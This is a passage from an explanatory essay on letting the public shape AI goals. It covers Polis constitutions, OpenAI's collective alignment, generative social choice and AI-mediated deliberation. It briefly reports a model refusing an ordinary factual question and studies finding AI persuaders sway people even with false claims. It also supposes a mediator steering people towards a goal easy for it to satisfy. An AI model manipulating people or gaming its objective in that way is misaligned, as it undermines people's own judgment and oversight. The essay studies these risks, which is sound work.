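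More surprisingly, the model trained on the public's rules gave answers to political questions that were slightly less like Americans' own opinions, whether liberal or conservative. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to take a side, as people had asked it to. So an AI can do what people want without sharing their opinions, and it could score lower for that on a test of how closely its views match the public's.

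When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence that it was real, while the other model refused to answer. Such examples suggest that the rules had an effect. But Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well the model followed the rules, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had not yet investigated whether models trained this way follow particular principles. Ahmed and colleagues later tested this for developers' own documents, with mixed results.

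The project also left the hardest part of public policy to the model, which is deciding what to do when two rules conflict. People voted on each rule separately, so they could, for example, support both being fair to older patients and saving as many years of life as possible without saying how much of one to give up for the other. Polis does let people respond to each other's ideas, but mostly by voting, with little chance to give reasons.

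### OpenAI's collective alignment

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a similar project with even less discussion. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec, which the participants had not read, and the researchers compared the two sets of rankings.

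People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The agreement may not reflect the Spec alone, because the model that applied it had already learned from human preference data.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes, with a language model drafting some and a researcher drafting others. After an internal review, it adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. The company did not ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. It also acknowledges that people judged each answer without weighing wider effects. For instance, somebody may want a chatbot to write erotica without having considered children's safety, which another participant might raise in a discussion.

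Here the public supplied evidence and the company made the decisions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in collective alignment and similar methods, but it is unclear whether a second round has followed.

### Several statements instead of one

An AI can describe the main positions people hold instead of looking for one statement that everyone can accept. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to do this with a mathematical guarantee that the result represents people in proportion to their numbers.

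Suppose 100 people have written down their views on abortion, and an AI has to summarise them in five statements, each representing 20 people. The guarantee is that if 20 or more people would all rate some other statement at least 8 out of 10, at least one of them is assigned a statement they rate 8 or higher. The same holds for any other rating in place of 8, and for every statement anyone could write, not just those that participants proposed.

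The method builds the list one statement at a time:

1. The AI looks for the statement whose 20th-highest rating, among the people still waiting, is as high as possible.
2. It assigns that statement to the 20 people who like it most.
3. It removes them and repeats the process with everyone else.

To see why this works, suppose 20 people would all give some statement an 8, but each received one they rated below 8. When the first round to include any of them began, all 20 were still waiting, so the AI could have chosen the statement they liked. The one it chose must have been at least as good by its own test, so all 20 people assigned in that round gave theirs at least 8. At least one of them belonged to the original group, which contradicts the assumption that everyone in that group received a statement they rated below 8.

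The argument makes two strong assumptions, that the language model can predict exactly how each person would rate any statement and that it can find the best of all possible statements. If the model predicts an 8 for someone who would really give a 3, the guarantee holds only for the predicted rating. The model also has to read everyone's opinions at once, which is difficult when the text is long. Fish and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this with a manageable number of queries unless people's preferences have some structure, in which case random samples of participants can be enough.

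Real models don't meet these assumptions, so Fish and colleagues also tested the method on people. They collected opinions on abortion policy from 100 Americans and produced five statements. In a new sample of 100 people, 84 said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one felt less than "well" represented. A follow-up with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (2025), had GPT-4o write many candidates for each statement on the list, since any one attempt might miss the best statement.

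The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it holds if just one of the 20 people gets a statement they rate at 8. A group of 19 has no guarantee. People can also feel perfectly represented by a statement and still reject the law that a government chooses, because five statements about abortion don't determine which law to pass. The list may be most useful for checking a policy before adopting it. If an AI can't find a policy that the people represented by each of the five statements could accept, it could report that to elected officials instead of choosing for them.

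### Who takes part, and who asks the questions

Most of the Habermas Machine's users were crowdworkers, and too few were over 65. The American project could not balance its sample by race. OpenAI's participants all had to read English. Better recruitment can fix much of this imbalance. The Habermas Machine also worked about as well with the representative assembly as with crowdworkers.

A balanced sample does not guarantee equal influence, though. If the reward model predicts rankings less accurately for some people, such as those who write in non-standard English, it is more likely to choose statements they dislike. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the model's predictions so they can correct mistakes. People could also misstate their opinions to influence the result, and they would be more tempted to do so when the outcome is a real law.

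The choice of questions can steer even a perfectly representative group. For the Habermas Machine, a language model wrote most of the questions, and the researchers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. OpenAI chose the prompts for its participants. Palomo Hernández, in work discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), argues that the training data, the quantity the AI maximises and the way it combines opinions all build in a view of what deliberation is for. In *Bringing AI participation down to scale*, Moats and Ganguly (2025) find that the ten public-participation projects OpenAI funded in 2023 shared unspoken assumptions, and they encourage forms of participation from outside the technology industry.

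Polis is a partial answer, since participants can add their own statements. But when some Americans suggested that an AI should report illegal activity, the researchers removed the idea without a vote because changing the constitution would not give the model a way to report anything. That was a sensible technical reason, but a group that could discuss it might have asked for a different system. No process can leave every question open, so someone independent of the AI's developer should probably set the agenda, and participants should have a way to change it.

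### Agreement that says very little

An AI that maximises endorsement can easily succeed by writing something so vague that nobody objects. "We should be fair to refugees while protecting our borders" might win nearly everyone's approval, but it would be almost useless as a goal for an AI because it leaves open how many refugees to admit. Whoever turned it into a formula would have to choose how much weight to give each aim, and people could reject the result for the same reasons they could reject any other formula.

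Tessler and colleagues found that the Habermas Machine wrote informative statements for groups of five, but they warn that larger groups might get short, bland ones. They suggest splitting 1,000 people into 100 tables of ten. The machine would find common ground at each table, then among clusters of ten tables, then among the ten clusters. People could check the statement at each level, which is easier than checking a summary of 1,000 opinions. But the machine could also drop points of disagreement at each level, and nobody has yet shown that the method works at that size.

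Volpe, another critic discussed in *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs*, argues that aiming for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself, and that Habermas never said consensus should be the purpose of deliberation. Tessler and colleagues had already considered the more general doubt about whether agreement is worth aiming for in their 2024 paper. They pointed out that a group statement can describe a disagreement, and that people may endorse it because they think the process was fair. For choosing policies, a clear disagreement is often more useful than a vague agreement. If a group says it wants more refugees admitted but is split on whether to raise taxes to house them, a government knows what it still has to decide.

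### Could the mediator change people's minds?

A mediator that everyone talks to in private is in a good position to influence them. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups moved towards a position more often when the machine's statements leaned that way, and found no significant link. This is only mildly reassuring, because the test measured which side a statement was on, not how convincing it was, and the machine was not trying to persuade anyone.

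An AI that does try can be very good at it. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, first released in June 2026, ran four experiments with 6,923 people. In three of them, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The table shows how far each kind of human persuader moved them, compared with a chat about something non-political:

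| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's additional shift |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen crowdworkers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Crowdworkers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics and done about eight hours of paid research, and they could win up to £1,000. Coaching from the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it. In the fourth experiment, an AI increased donations to Save the Children, compared with a neutral chat, by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did.

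The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can give. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than the coached debaters. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally persuasive, and people could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

Among people who opposed a policy at first, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person. If 50 members of a 100-person assembly opposed a plan and each of them talked to the AI, about 24 would switch, and the plan would pass 74 to 26.

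Most of the effect then wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, it had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. This limits the danger for opinion in general but increases it when an AI's goal depends on a single vote. The AI would keep pursuing what people thought on the day of the assembly, even after most of them had changed their minds back. A second vote some months later, before anyone set the goal, would catch much of this reversal.

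These experiments tested AI as a persuader. A mediator that writes one short statement for a whole group has far less opportunity to change people's minds. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial in which an AI suggested more constructive messages to people who were discussing politics. Their partners reported better conversations and both sides became more willing to let opponents speak, but nobody's policy positions changed measurably.

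Some of the proposed additions increase the risk. Tessler and colleagues suggest that an AI could answer participants' questions, correct misinformation and help them work out their views before the group meets. That would supply the information missing from the Habermas Machine's assembly. But a long private conversation full of facts is also the format in which Hackenburg and colleagues found AI most persuasive, and Tessler and colleagues themselves warn about manipulation.

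Fact-checked briefing material, limits on how much the AI mediator can write, and a human facilitator who reviews its statements would all help. The mediator should also be separate from the AI that will choose the policy, because a single system doing both could steer people towards a goal that is easy for it to satisfy. Separation would not help if one company controlled both systems, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that developers can decide which positions their models will argue for.

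### Do people accept the policies that follow?

None of these studies took a goal that people had reached through deliberation, had an AI choose a policy to pursue it, and then asked people whether they accepted the policy. The Habermas Machine's users endorsed statements, Huang and colleagues tested a chatbot, OpenAI revised a document, and Fish and colleagues asked people whether they felt represented. Tessler and colleagues (2026) treat long-term acceptance as an open question, along with whether people would deliberate in good faith when the political stakes are real.

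The kidney formula comes closest, since people deliberated about what it should count and patient groups approved of the result. But it was one case, over 20 years, and no AI was searching for unexpected ways to score well on the formula. People can support a set of aims and still reject the results, as Ofqual found. Deliberation might have exposed the problem with Ofqual's grades earlier if somebody had asked what would happen to a good student at a school with poor past results. For that, participants would have needed to see examples of actual results, not just the aims.

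A town could test this on a modest decision, such as a new bus timetable. One random group of residents would answer a poll about what the timetable should achieve, and another would deliberate on the same question. The same AI would then design a timetable for each group's goal, and residents would rate both without knowing which was which. The town could run each timetable for a few months and ask for ratings again. The ratings from residents in neither group would matter most, because almost everyone affected by a real policy will not have taken part in the deliberation.
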